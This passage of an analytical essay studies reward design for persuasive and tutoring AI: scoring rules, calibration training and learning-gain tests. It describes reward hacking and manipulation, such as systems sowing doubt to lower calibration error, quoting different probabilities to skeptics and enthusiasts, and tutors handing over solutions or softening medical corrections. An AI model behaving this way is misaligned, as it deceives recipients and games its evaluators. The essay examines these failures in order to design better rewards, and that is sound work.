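$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

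Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so zero is ideal. Resolution measures how well the credences separate claims that come true from claims that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Adding up the errors over all 100 cardinals gives:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
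| Picks five front-runners | 0.052 | 0.190 | 0.990 | 0.852 |

The second forecaster loses 0.052 through miscalibration and gains 0.190 through resolution, so the Brier score ranks her first.

A persuasive system trained to minimize expected calibration error (ECE) could succeed by spreading doubt. Suppose half the claims in a pool are true, and a recipient gives 0.8 to all the true ones and 0.2 to all the false ones. She distinguishes every true claim from every false one, but her ECE is 0.2 because she is underconfident. If the system convinces her that nobody can know, and she gives 0.5 to every claim, her ECE falls to zero while her squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.25. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges that supply training rewards. A judge that always gives the base rate has an ECE of zero, so the paper compares judges by Brier score and log loss.

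### Training a model on what its readers conclude

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used a proper scoring rule to reward a model's writing in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts from it, so the reward scores the reader's forecast. A reader function $f$ takes a question $x$ and a text $z$ and returns a probability for each possible answer, much as a doctor might read a clinical note and conclude that condition A is 20% likely and condition B 80%. If the correct answer is $y$, the reward is the log score $\ln f(x,z)_y$.

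The researchers started with Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and first had to teach it to express doubt. They had it write eight paragraphs on each topic, then had another model, Claude 2, merge them into one summary that stated each claim with a confidence based on how many paragraphs contained it. They fine-tuned Llama on these summaries, and then trained it on the reward as follows:

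1. Take a trivia question with a known answer, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's apple barrel, and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. Have the model write the paragraph.
3. Have a surrogate reader list the answers that the paragraph offers and give each a probability.
4. Reward the model with the log of the probability on the correct answer.

The surrogate reader, a pair of smaller models trained to imitate Claude's forecasts, serves as a reward model. Because it rates each answer separately, it could assign every answer a probability of 1 and give full reward regardless of which answer was correct. Band and colleagues added a penalty for probabilities that don't sum to 1, and proved that the reward stays strictly proper if the penalty is large enough.

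A further penalty discourages drift from the starting model. Let $\pi(z \mid r)$ be the probability that the model in training writes text $z$ for request $r$, and $\pi_0(z \mid r)$ the probability that the fine-tuned starting model would. Leaving out the sum-to-1 penalty, training maximizes the average of

$$\ln f(x,z)_y - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(z \mid r)}{\pi_0(z \mid r)}.$$

The second term penalizes text that the starting model would rarely produce. Without it, training could lead the model to odd phrasings that score well with the surrogate reader but mean little to a person.

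On 1,008 trivia questions, human readers' forecasts came out like this:

| Training of the model | Readers' accuracy (%) | Readers' ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers | 59.6 | 0.404 |
| Fine-tuned on hedged summaries | 57.4 | 0.163 |
| The same, then rewarded with the log score | 60.1 | 0.116 |

Most of the drop in ECE from 0.404 to 0.116 came from the model expressing any doubt at all. The model rewarded for correct answers wrote without hedging and its readers took it as certain, so their ECE is their error rate of about 40%. The log-score reward accounts only for the drop from 0.163 to 0.116, and the confidence intervals of those two figures overlap. A similar drop, from 0.166 to 0.108, is clear with a simulated reader and 11,313 questions. The model trained with the log-score reward did worse on unfamiliar subjects, with an ECE of 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342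 on biomedical ones, but the model rewarded for correct answers did worse still, at 0.439 and 0.620.

None of this tested persuasion. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer and to interpret the paragraphs literally. The readers also saw the correct answer, because they had to mark whether the paragraph's top answer matched it. Only 15 of 117 applicants passed the screening, and the researchers later dropped five of those for disagreeing too often with Claude. These choices make sense for testing whether a text conveys a probability. But they remove the things that make persuasion difficult, such as a prior opinion or distrust of the source, and a reader with no opinion and complete trust adopts whatever probability the text gives.

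### Rewards for a model's own forecasts

Later work with scoring-rule rewards has mostly scored the model's own confidence rather than the reader's. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed that models trained only on whether their answers are right learn to guess confidently. They instead trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the usual reward, while accuracy barely changed (62.1% versus 63.0%). Averaged over six other datasets, ECE was 0.21 versus 0.46.

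The log score would not have worked here, even though it is proper. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 50% confidence yields an average reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while giving an answer that is certainly wrong with zero confidence yields 0. With the Brier score, the first option yields 0.25 and the second still yields 0. So adding a proper scoring rule to another reward can encourage deliberately wrong answers, depending on the rule.

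Adding another reward can also break propriety. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), honesty is optimal under smooth rewards only if $f'(c)/(c-1) = g'(c)/c$, where $f(c)$ is the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ is the reward for a wrong one. Adding a bonus for sounding confident breaks this equality. With a Brier reward plus a bonus of 0.2 times the stated confidence, for example, the best report for a true probability of 0.7 is 0.8. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyzes this kind of inflated confidence when training also rewards a model for acting autonomously.

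Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five strictly proper rules by training the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about real events in the news, such as whether a tariff would end by a certain date, and testing it on 965 others. Training with the Brier score cut average squared error from 0.186 to 0.165, and the log score did almost exactly as well. The log score gave the best calibration, cutting expected calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043, while a rule that concentrates on probabilities near 0.5 cut it only to 0.095. In theory all five rules reward honesty equally, so the differences come from how each one affects what the model learns in a limited amount of training. The ranking of the rules is tentative because most of the comparisons use a single training run and three of the five authors work for the company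 whose software built the questions.

Turtel and colleagues left out the penalty that Band and colleagues used to keep the trained model close to the original, because it trades forecast quality against that closeness and so weakens the incentive for honesty. They could do without it because real outcomes supplied the reward, which left no surrogate reader for the model to exploit. A persuasive system trained on predicted reactions would probably need the penalty.

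This research helps with one part of persuasion, because a system needs a good estimate of a claim's probability before it can deliberately lead someone to the right level of confidence in it. But a well-calibrated system may still leave people badly calibrated, because people don't simply adopt the numbers they hear.

### How the reward pays for exaggeration

People often discount what a persuader tells them, and a reward based on their final credence then pays the system to exaggerate. To see how much, it helps to work in odds, $q/(1-q)$. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the recipient starts at credence $q_0$, hears a stated probability $s$, and moves a fraction $w$ of the way toward it on the scale of log-odds:

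$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = (1-w)\ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + w\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Let her start at 0.5 and move halfway, so $w = 0.5$. Her final odds are then the square root of the stated odds. If the true probability is 0.8 and the system honestly states 0.8, she ends at odds of 2 to 1, or 0.667. Her expected log score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.667 + 0.2 \ln 0.333 = -0.544.$$

To bring her to the correct odds of 4 to 1, the system has to state 16 to 1, which is a probability of 0.94. She then ends at 0.8, with an expected log score of

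$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.500.$$

No credence scores better than that, so training favors the exaggeration. The Brier score and every other strictly proper rule have the same problem. Propriety guarantees that the recipient's expected score is best when her credence is the true one, but it doesn't constrain what the system tells her to get her there.

The most profitable statement also depends on where she starts:

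| Recipient's starting credence | Stated probability that leaves her at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |

A system that can guess people's opinions would therefore tell a skeptic that a claim is 97% likely to be true and an enthusiast that the same claim is 64% likely. Both would end up with the right credence, but they would have good reason to feel deceived if they compared the numbers they were given.

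Band and colleagues could not have seen this, because the honest statement scores best for a reader who takes every number literally ($w = 1$). *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), an earlier paper, comes closer to the persuasive case. It adjusts an AI's advice to minimize the log loss of the person's answer after hearing it, and gives examples in which advice that is more or less confident than the evidence warrants helps.

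Exaggeration that gives one recipient an accurate belief can still mislead others who hear it. A recipient who trusts the system completely and hears 0.94 will believe 0.94, which lowers her expected log score by 0.115 compared with hearing the truth, while the person who moves halfway gains only 0.044. Also, once people notice that the system overstates things, they discount what it says more, and it must overstate further to have the same effect. If they move only a quarter of the way, it has to state 0.996 to leave them at 0.8. Eventually the system gives nearly everything it considers likely a number close to 1, and people can learn little from its numbers.

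### Scoring what the system says as well

An obvious remedy is to score the system's own statement alongside the recipient's credence. If $S$ is the log score, the reward becomes $S(q,t) + \lambda S(s,t)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on the system's own accuracy. For the recipient who starts at 0.5 and moves halfway, the most profitable statements are:

| Weight on the system's statement ($\lambda$) | Best statement | Recipient ends at |
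|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The weight therefore reduces exaggeration but never quite eliminates it, and as the model's reports become more honest, her belief ends up further from the truth. A developer who wants honest numbers is better off with a fixed rule that the persuasive model may not alter the probability. Another model, trained like the one in Damani and colleagues' experiment, could supply that probability, while the persuasive model chooses only the explanation. In the example, she would end at 0.667 unless the explanation gave her a good reason to move further, which is arguably how persuasion should work.

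A system can also exaggerate in words, though. It could quote 80% and then spend three paragraphs describing the claim as practically settled. To catch this, a developer could score the forecast of a second reader who takes the whole text literally. Band and colleagues built something similar for biographies. Claude assigned probabilities to phrases using a 1990 human study that put "likely" at 0.75 and "almost certain" at 0.95. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, score text directly. Among proper scoring rules, under which a writer does best by reporting honestly, they look for the one whose scores are closest to a reference such as human ratings. Neither approach would stop a system from paltering, which means misleading readers with true statements.

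The other option is to change how recipients discount what the AI tells them. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested whether people use AI advice better when their confidence in their own judgment is well calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI, participants whose self-confidence had been calibrated were more likely to side with whichever party was more confident. Their final accuracy exceeded the AI's 75%, while that of the group without calibration did not. Calibration improved only some aspects of how people relied on the AI, but the result suggests that people can learn to discount more sensibly. Getting them to stop discounting altogether would remove the AI's incentive to exaggerate, but it would also produce the blind deference that makes accurate belief fragile.

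### Getting honest probabilities from people

All of this assumes that recipients can report their credences, but the numbers people type into a survey are noisy. Some people enter 50 to mean that they have no idea. Even in Band and colleagues' study, where readers only had to interpret a text literally, their confidence ratings correlated with Claude's at just 0.63 for the final model.

Random noise adds about the same amount to squared error before and after a conversation, so it mostly cancels out of the average gain. The log score is more sensitive to extreme errors, because a single answer of 0% on a claim that turns out to be true scores minus infinity. Band and colleagues therefore didn't use it to evaluate readers, and in training they treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001. Even with that limit, an answer of 0% on a true claim loses 9.2 points, about 15 times the expected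 loss from honestly reporting a probability of 0.7.

A bigger difficulty is that outcomes are noisy. Suppose a conversation moves someone from 0.6 to 0.7 on a claim whose probability is 0.7. Her squared error falls by 0.07 if the claim turns out true and rises by 0.13 if it turns out false, an average improvement of 0.01. Even with perfect self-reports, an evaluator needs about 340 independent claims before that improvement is twice its standard error, whereas a measure of attitude change records the ten-point movement directly.

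Researchers can pay people for honest answers by tying a bonus to a proper scoring rule. Suppose the bonus is £1 times one minus the squared error. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely expects 79p if she says so and 78p if she says 80%. The honest answer is best, but only by a penny, so she has little reason to think hard unless the stakes are much higher. She can also collect a guaranteed 75p by answering 50%, which will tempt people who dislike risk. Paying in lottery tickets for one fixed prize removes this temptation in theory, because the score then changes only her chance of winning.

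Prizes for the best forecaster are worse than no payment. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing his answers to maximize his chance of winning. Bonuses for correct answers, like those in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, reveal only which option a person thinks more likely. Any payment for accuracy also gives recipients a reason to copy the AI's estimate whether or not they believe it. An evaluator could mistake that for a change of mind, so it is worth asking recipients again some weeks later, when they may have forgotten the estimate.

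### Waiting for the answers

Answers to trivia questions can be scored immediately, but the claims for which calibration matters most may take months or years to resolve. Developers of forecasting models avoid the wait by backtesting, which means giving a model only the information available on some past date and asking about events that have happened since. Paleka and colleagues show how easily later knowledge leaks into these tests. When they searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, the search engine returned articles on US politics, even though the date became associated with US politics only in 2021.

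Backtesting hardly works with human recipients, because a researcher can withhold last year's news from a model but can't make people forget it. The system therefore has to discuss questions that are still open, and the reward arrives after they resolve. Questions like those that Turtel and colleagues used resolve in 7 to 90 days. Disputes over the effects of a tax or a power plant can take much longer, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that held the conversation.

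Waiting for questions to resolve also yields less information than it would if the outcomes were independent, because many of them depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster in 2023 could have assumed one winner of the 2024 US presidential election and answered every question about 2025 accordingly. This strategy scores badly on average but extremely well about half the time. A developer who trains many persuasive systems and keeps the one with the best score on a single year's events might well pick one that persuaded people of a guess that happened to be right.

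A practical shortcut is to replace the missing outcome with a well-calibrated model's forecast and reward the system for bringing recipients' beliefs close to it. This makes the reward immediate and much less noisy, but its accuracy depends on the forecast's. In the test by Turtel and colleagues, always giving the base rate of 28.5% would have had a squared error of 0.204, and the best trained model reached 0.165. Forecasts of that quality can correct someone who is far off, but when a well-informed person disagrees, the reward risks moving them away from the truth, as a mistaken answer key would.

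## Understanding as the target

In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias* (454c to 455a, in the translation at the Perseus Digital Library), Socrates gets the orator Gorgias to agree that some persuasion produces knowledge and some produces only belief. Socrates argues that beliefs can be false but knowledge cannot, so believing something is different from having learned it. He adds that teachers also persuade people, since pupils who learn arithmetic come away convinced of it. Gorgias concedes that speeches in law courts and assemblies produce only belief.

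In Plato's *Gorgias*, the rhetorician Gorgias boasts that he has often talked patients into taking medicine or accepting surgery after their doctors had failed to. If the doctors were right, the patients ended up with an accurate belief, and perhaps the right degree of confidence in it, so a system that did what Gorgias did could score well on accuracy and calibration. But the patients could not have explained why they needed the treatment, or noticed if Gorgias had recommended the wrong one. Training for understanding would also require that the recipient grasp why a claim is true and be able to use that knowledge.

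Socrates says orators fail to teach because nobody can instruct a crowd in important matters in a short speech. This excuse is weaker for a chatbot, which can talk to a million people separately and answer each one's questions. Whether it teaches them depends largely on what its developer rewards.

### What understanding adds to true belief

Plato's word for knowledge, *episteme*, may be closer to what we now call understanding, according to scholars cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Most modern accounts describe understanding as a grasp of connections. Jonathan Kvanvig, for example, describes it as a grasp of how pieces of information explain and relate to one another. Catherine Elgin and others hold that this grasp lets people do things they otherwise couldn't, such as draw new inferences. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one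 she has never seen. Stephen Grimm adds that she can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest.

Suppose the woman from the wind-farm example now believes that wind farms lower electricity prices because they replace gas. Her belief includes a reason, but she might have memorized the whole sentence. In many electricity markets, the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price for everyone, and that plant often burns gas. If she understands this, she can work out that a new wind farm lowers prices most on windy evenings, when it replaces the most expensive gas plants, and hardly at all on still ones. If she has only memorized the sentence, she will probably say the wind farm lowers prices on both kinds of evening.

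The philosopher Alison Hills similarly argues that someone can accept a "because" claim on another person's word with only a dim sense of how its two halves are related. Understanding therefore offers some protection against trained deference, because trusting the system does not by itself enable someone to answer a question it never discussed.

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another just by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat thought that stating what you understand does not normally make the listener understand it. Grimm replies that it sometimes does. If you ask why I was late and I say "traffic", you understand at once, because you already know how traffic delays people. Both positions suggest that a system should find out what the recipient already knows before explaining anything. Training for attitude change rewards this only when it also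 helps persuade.

Understanding can also conflict with accuracy. Elgin holds that understanding sometimes comes from simplifications that depart from the truth, a view that Grimm mentions but sets aside in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (2006). The simplification that gas plants always set the price is false, since other plants sometimes do, but it could help the woman predict prices better than a list of true statements would. An evaluator who scored her credence in it would penalize a belief that helped her. The evaluator should therefore tell her where the simplification fails and test whether she remembers this.

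### The feeling of understanding

People can feel that they understand something when they don't, so asking them whether they understand is a poor measure of understanding, though it would be the easiest. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil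 called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

A persuasive chatbot could easily strengthen this illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem especially likely to overestimate their understanding when they watch someone else explain. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also mistake information they could easily get from an AI for their own knowledge. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, participants rated the AI that misled them as more informative than the one that corrected them. A system trained on ratings of its explanations could therefore learn to make people feel informed without teaching them much.

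Self-reported gains in political understanding may not reflect actual learning. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Participants mostly agreed that it had helped them understand politics better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. But people with a favorable attitude to AI reported larger gains, and daily chatbot users had 2.42 times the odds of reporting a higher gain compared with people who rarely or never used one. These people may have learned more, or they may have given more generous ratings. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) takes a better approach by treating changes in political knowledge and in confidence as separate outcomes. But it relates those changes to features of the conversations, so it can't establish that the chatbot's explanations caused them.

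### Learning gains and transfer tests

A more reliable approach is to give people the same test, or two equally hard versions of it, before and after the conversation. People who start with a high score have less room to improve, so education researchers often use the normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieves:

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{\text{maximum} - \text{pre}}.$$

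Suppose the woman scores 8 out of 20 on a test about wind power before the conversation and 14 after it. She has gained 6 of the 12 points available, so $g = 0.5$. Her neighbour goes from 16 to 18, gaining 2 of the 4 points available to him, so his $g$ is also 0.5.

When scores fall, the formula gives a bigger negative result for the same loss if the person started higher. If the neighbour drops from 16 to 14, his gain is −0.5, but someone who drops from 19 to 17 gets −2. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), a paper on training AI tutors, avoids this by using the plain difference whenever the score falls. A group's average gain also depends on how it is calculated. If one person goes from 8 to 14 and another stays at 18, their individual gains average 0.25, while the gain computed from their average scores (13 and 16) is 0.43. A developer has to choose one method in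 advance and use it throughout.

Even a large gain may reflect memory more than understanding. Three changes to the final test help to distinguish them:

- A transfer test uses new problems. Near transfer changes the numbers or the story but keeps the method, while far transfer moves to a different kind of problem.
- A delayed test comes days or weeks later, when the wording of the conversation has faded.
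- An unaided test takes the AI away, so the recipient cannot get her answers from it.

All of this takes more work than asking three survey questions. A single question also gives noisy results, since each person either gets it right or doesn't. If a conversation raises the share of people who answer a transfer question correctly from 50% to 60%, an evaluator needs about 200 people in each group before the difference is twice its standard error. The test before the conversation can teach people what to look out for, so a control group should take both tests without the conversation.

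### What happens when the AI is taken away

Testing people without the AI can reverse the result. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomized trial in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial included nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI. They all then took a test on the same material. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports these results, relative to students who practised without AI:

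| Help during practice | Practice problems solved correctly | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | No difference |

A developer who rewarded success on practice problems would have rated ordinary ChatGPT much better than no AI, even though its users learned less. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch". Withholding the answer removed most of the harm, but students who used the tutor did no better on the test than students without AI, despite doing far better in practice. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

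In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues compared a custom AI tutor with Harvard classes in which students work on problems together and get feedback from experienced teachers. Over two consecutive weeks, 194 physics students each took one lesson with the AI and one in class, in an order that varied between students. The lessons covered surface tension and fluid flow. Students learned significantly more with the AI, and in less time. KQED reports that Kestin gave the AI the feedback notes he planned to use in class and instructed it to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer.

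The Turkish and Harvard results are compatible because the trials made different comparisons. The Turkish trial compared practice with and without AI, while the Harvard trial compared two complete lessons, one of which used an AI that the teachers had carefully prepared. The Harvard trial covered only two weeks of physics, so it can't show how much students retain months later. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes two other randomized trials, in which AI built into live, chat-based mathematics tutoring improved students' results. In one of them, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15, a human tutor approved or edited each reply from Google's LearnLM before the student saw it.

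These trials make it plausible that a chatbot can teach people something about energy policy. But the lessons covered mathematics and physics, where the students weren't already committed to a wrong answer and had no reason to suspect the teacher of an ulterior motive.

### Training a tutor on what students can do

Students in those experiments used tutors that followed instructions or worked under a human's supervision. Training a tutor by rewarding it for what its students learn takes far more conversations, so researchers use simulated students, usually language models. It is doubtful that these simulated students learn enough like people, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) cautions that it is hard to tell whether the resulting tutors are reliable without first verifying the simulated students.

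Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, rewarded a tutor partly for replies after which the student was likely to get the next question right. They collected four candidate replies at each point in a mathematics conversation, one from a human and three from language models. A student model predicted the probability $y$ that the next answer would be correct, and GPT-4o rated the teaching from 1 to 10, rescaled to a value $r$ between 0 and 1. Each reply's score was $0.5y + 0.5r$. They then trained a small Llama model to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each of 9,662 pairs.

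The predicted share of correct answers rose to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors, while the teaching rating stayed close to GPT-4o's. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor raised the share mainly by asking easier questions. In one conversation, a student was trying to work out the profit on strawberries that cost \$50 a dozen and sell for \$30 a half dozen. GPT-4o explained the profit per half dozen and asked for the total, and the predicted chance of a correct answer was 59%. The trained tutor asked for \$50 divided by 2, and the predicted chance was 84%. An easier question raises the score even when the student learns nothing, although breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching. The predictions came from a student model, and no real student took part. Two human raters preferred the trained tutor's replies, but they barely agreed about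 which replies would lead to correct answers.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, moved the test to the end of the conversation. One language model acted as the tutor and another as the student, and training ran as follows:

1. The two models hold eight separate conversations about the same mathematics problem, each up to 16 turns long.
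2. After each conversation, the student model attempts the problem several times with the whole conversation in view. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate.
3. Other models judge whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its help was suitable. If any of them rejects the conversation, the reward falls by a penalty $\lambda$.
4. Training makes the tutor's replies more likely if their conversation scored above the average of the eight, and less likely if it scored below.

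The penalty had a large effect:

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4 |

With no penalty, the tutor produced the largest improvement by telling the student the answer. The medical tutor in *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) likewise learned to reveal the diagnosis early when its reward emphasized whether a group of students reached the correct one. It also sometimes softened or avoided corrections of dangerous medical reasoning, which kept the conversation pleasant. A persuasive system that had to keep people talking would have the same incentive.

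### A harder test, and its limits

Macina and colleagues tried to make it useless for the tutor to give away the answer. They built 8,671 pairs of problems. In each pair, the tutor teaches one problem, and the other is a variant that uses the same method with different numbers or a different story. The student model attempts the variant 16 times before the conversation and 16 times after it. During the later attempts, all the tutor's messages are hidden, so the student can draw only on what it wrote itself. The reward is the normalized gain between the two sets of attempts, reduced for long-winded tutoring, but the tutor gets a fixed penalty if it says anything false or hands over the solution.

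A small tutor trained without that penalty gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for one trained with it. Their gains were almost identical, at 0.23 and 0.25 respectively. The student model seems to benefit about as much from copying a solution into its own messages as from working it out, so the harder test alone does not discourage giving solutions away. Each version had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

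The gain was also a weak measure of the tutor's quality. Two models that gave away the answer in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the best trained tutor. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement comes from the student's own attempts, and base their claims about teaching quality on separate benchmarks. The training worked well by those measures. On one set of conversations, a model trained to recognize good teaching scored the largest tutor's replies above human teachers' replies in 89% of comparisons.

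Training also changed how the largest tutor taught. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves, although they were not part of the reward. But the tutor stopped assigning independent work altogether. Practising alone helps over many problems, and the reward covered only one. A harder question would not fix this form of teaching to the test, because the tutor drops whatever helps only after the test. A persuasive system tested right after a conversation might similarly never suggest that the recipient read a report from the other side.

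A developer could test later, but would then lose the main advantage of simulated students, which is that the student model can make 16 fresh attempts from the same state. A person remembers her first attempt and reads other things in the following weeks.

Other researchers have tried to build better simulated students. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor that teaches through questions, using a simulated student whose behaviour researchers can control. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated individual learners using records of real chess players, English learners and mathematics students, and used one of the simulations to train a chess tutor. Expert players rated that tutor more accurate and better at guiding people than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. These ratings don't measure whether anyone's chess improved, and none of the training experiments by Scarlatos,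 Dinucu-Jianu, Macina or Yang and their colleagues measured learning in people.

### Every argument for and none against

A policy, unlike mathematics, has opposing sides. The woman could finish her conversation able to explain every argument for the wind farm but none against it. She could say why it lowers prices, how it cuts emissions and what it pays the local council, and she could apply each argument to a village she has never heard of. All her new beliefs would be true and she would have passed a transfer test on each, yet she would be in a poor position to decide whether to support the wind farm.

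Philosophers have a distinction that fits her situation. Understanding why something is so can be narrow, whereas understanding a subject involves a large network of claims and how they bear on one another. She understands why the wind farm has each of its benefits but does not understand the choice facing the village. As with belief accuracy, the score depends on which questions the evaluator asks. Suppose the test has ten questions about benefits, of which she can answer two beforehand, and ten about drawbacks, of which she can answer four. Two conversations of equal length might produce these results:

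| Conversation | Benefits, after | Drawbacks, after | Gain on benefits | Gain on drawbacks | Gain on all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 9 | 4 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two-sided | 5 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

An evaluator who asks only about benefits scores the one-sided conversation much higher. If the evaluator also asks about drawbacks, the one-sided conversation still has the higher total, perhaps because explaining one mechanism thoroughly answers several questions at once. Rewarding the lower of the two gains, on benefits or on drawbacks, would reverse the ranking, with 0.38 for the two-sided conversation and 0 for the one-sided conversation.

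One-sided teaching can be acceptable when the audience also hears the other side, as a jury does in court. But a chatbot that an operator has set up to promote wind farms usually has no opponent in the conversation, and its users may never look for opposing arguments.

Transfer questions can also draw on both sides of the debate. The rule that the most expensive plant sets the price explains why wind lowers bills, but it also means that prices fall when every wind farm in the region is producing, so the owners earn least per unit when they produce most. That makes it harder for them to manage without subsidies. A recipient who understands the rule should be able to reach this conclusion with a little prompting, while one who has learned it only as an argument for wind farms may not. Questions like this are probably the best defense against one-sided teaching, because a system cannot easily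 prepare someone for them without explaining how the market works.

### Asking for the opposing case

In a more demanding test, the recipient states the best case against the position that the system favors. If the system favors a wind farm, for example, opponents of the wind farm could mark her answer, ideally alongside answers by real opponents and without knowing who wrote which. If they can't tell hers from the others, she has understood their case. Answers are easier to mark when the dispute is about costs and effects than when it is about moral questions.

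A system can coach a recipient for this test too. It could teach her a short script of objections to recite without understanding them. It could also teach her only the weakest objections, each with a rebuttal, so that she knows what opponents say but thinks only a fool would say it. A marker who only checks which arguments she mentions would give full credit in both cases. Opponents marking her answers would notice the weak objections, and follow-up questions about a different site would show that she had memorized a script.

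The test has another problem when one side is wrong. Rewarding the lower of two gains would push a system to put as much effort into the case for a conspiracy theory as into the case against it, and people who hear the case for the theory may come to believe it. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o increased people's belief in such theories even when it was told to use only accurate claims. GPT-4o was trying to persuade them, so a neutral explanation would probably do less damage, but a developer should still measure the recipient's credence along with her ability to explain the arguments. Someone who can state the case for a false theory and gives it a credence of 0.05 has learned something useful. If her credence has risen to 0.6, she has learned the theory's arguments but not what is wrong with them.

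## Robustness to counterargument as the target

Someone who has heard only the case for a wind farm will sooner or later meet a person who opposes it. If her new opinion collapses at the first objection, the conversation did her little good, even if the opinion was right. To measure robustness to counterargument, an evaluator records her belief before the message, after the message, and once more after a counterargument:

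$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{after counterargument} - \text{before}}{\text{after message} - \text{before}}.$$

Suppose a woman rates her belief that a planned wind farm will lower local bills at 40 out of 100. A conversation raises this to 70, and an opponent's reply lowers it to 64. She has kept 24 of the 30 points, so the retained share is 0.8. The share would be 0 if she returned to 40, and above 1 if the counterargument strengthened her belief. It would be negative if she ended below her starting point, as happened in the experiments by Costello and colleagues when corrections reversed conspiracy beliefs that AI had induced.

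The share is a poor reward on its own because it ignores the size of the change. A message that moves her from 40 to 42 scores a perfect 1.0 if she stays at 42. The share is also erratic when changes are small. If someone moves by one point and then drifts by two, the score is 3 if the drift is in the same direction and −1 if it is in the opposite direction. A developer could instead reward the number of points retained (24 in the example), averaged over many people. But this is still attitude change, measured after an opponent has spoken, and it takes no more account of the truth than attitude change measured earlier.

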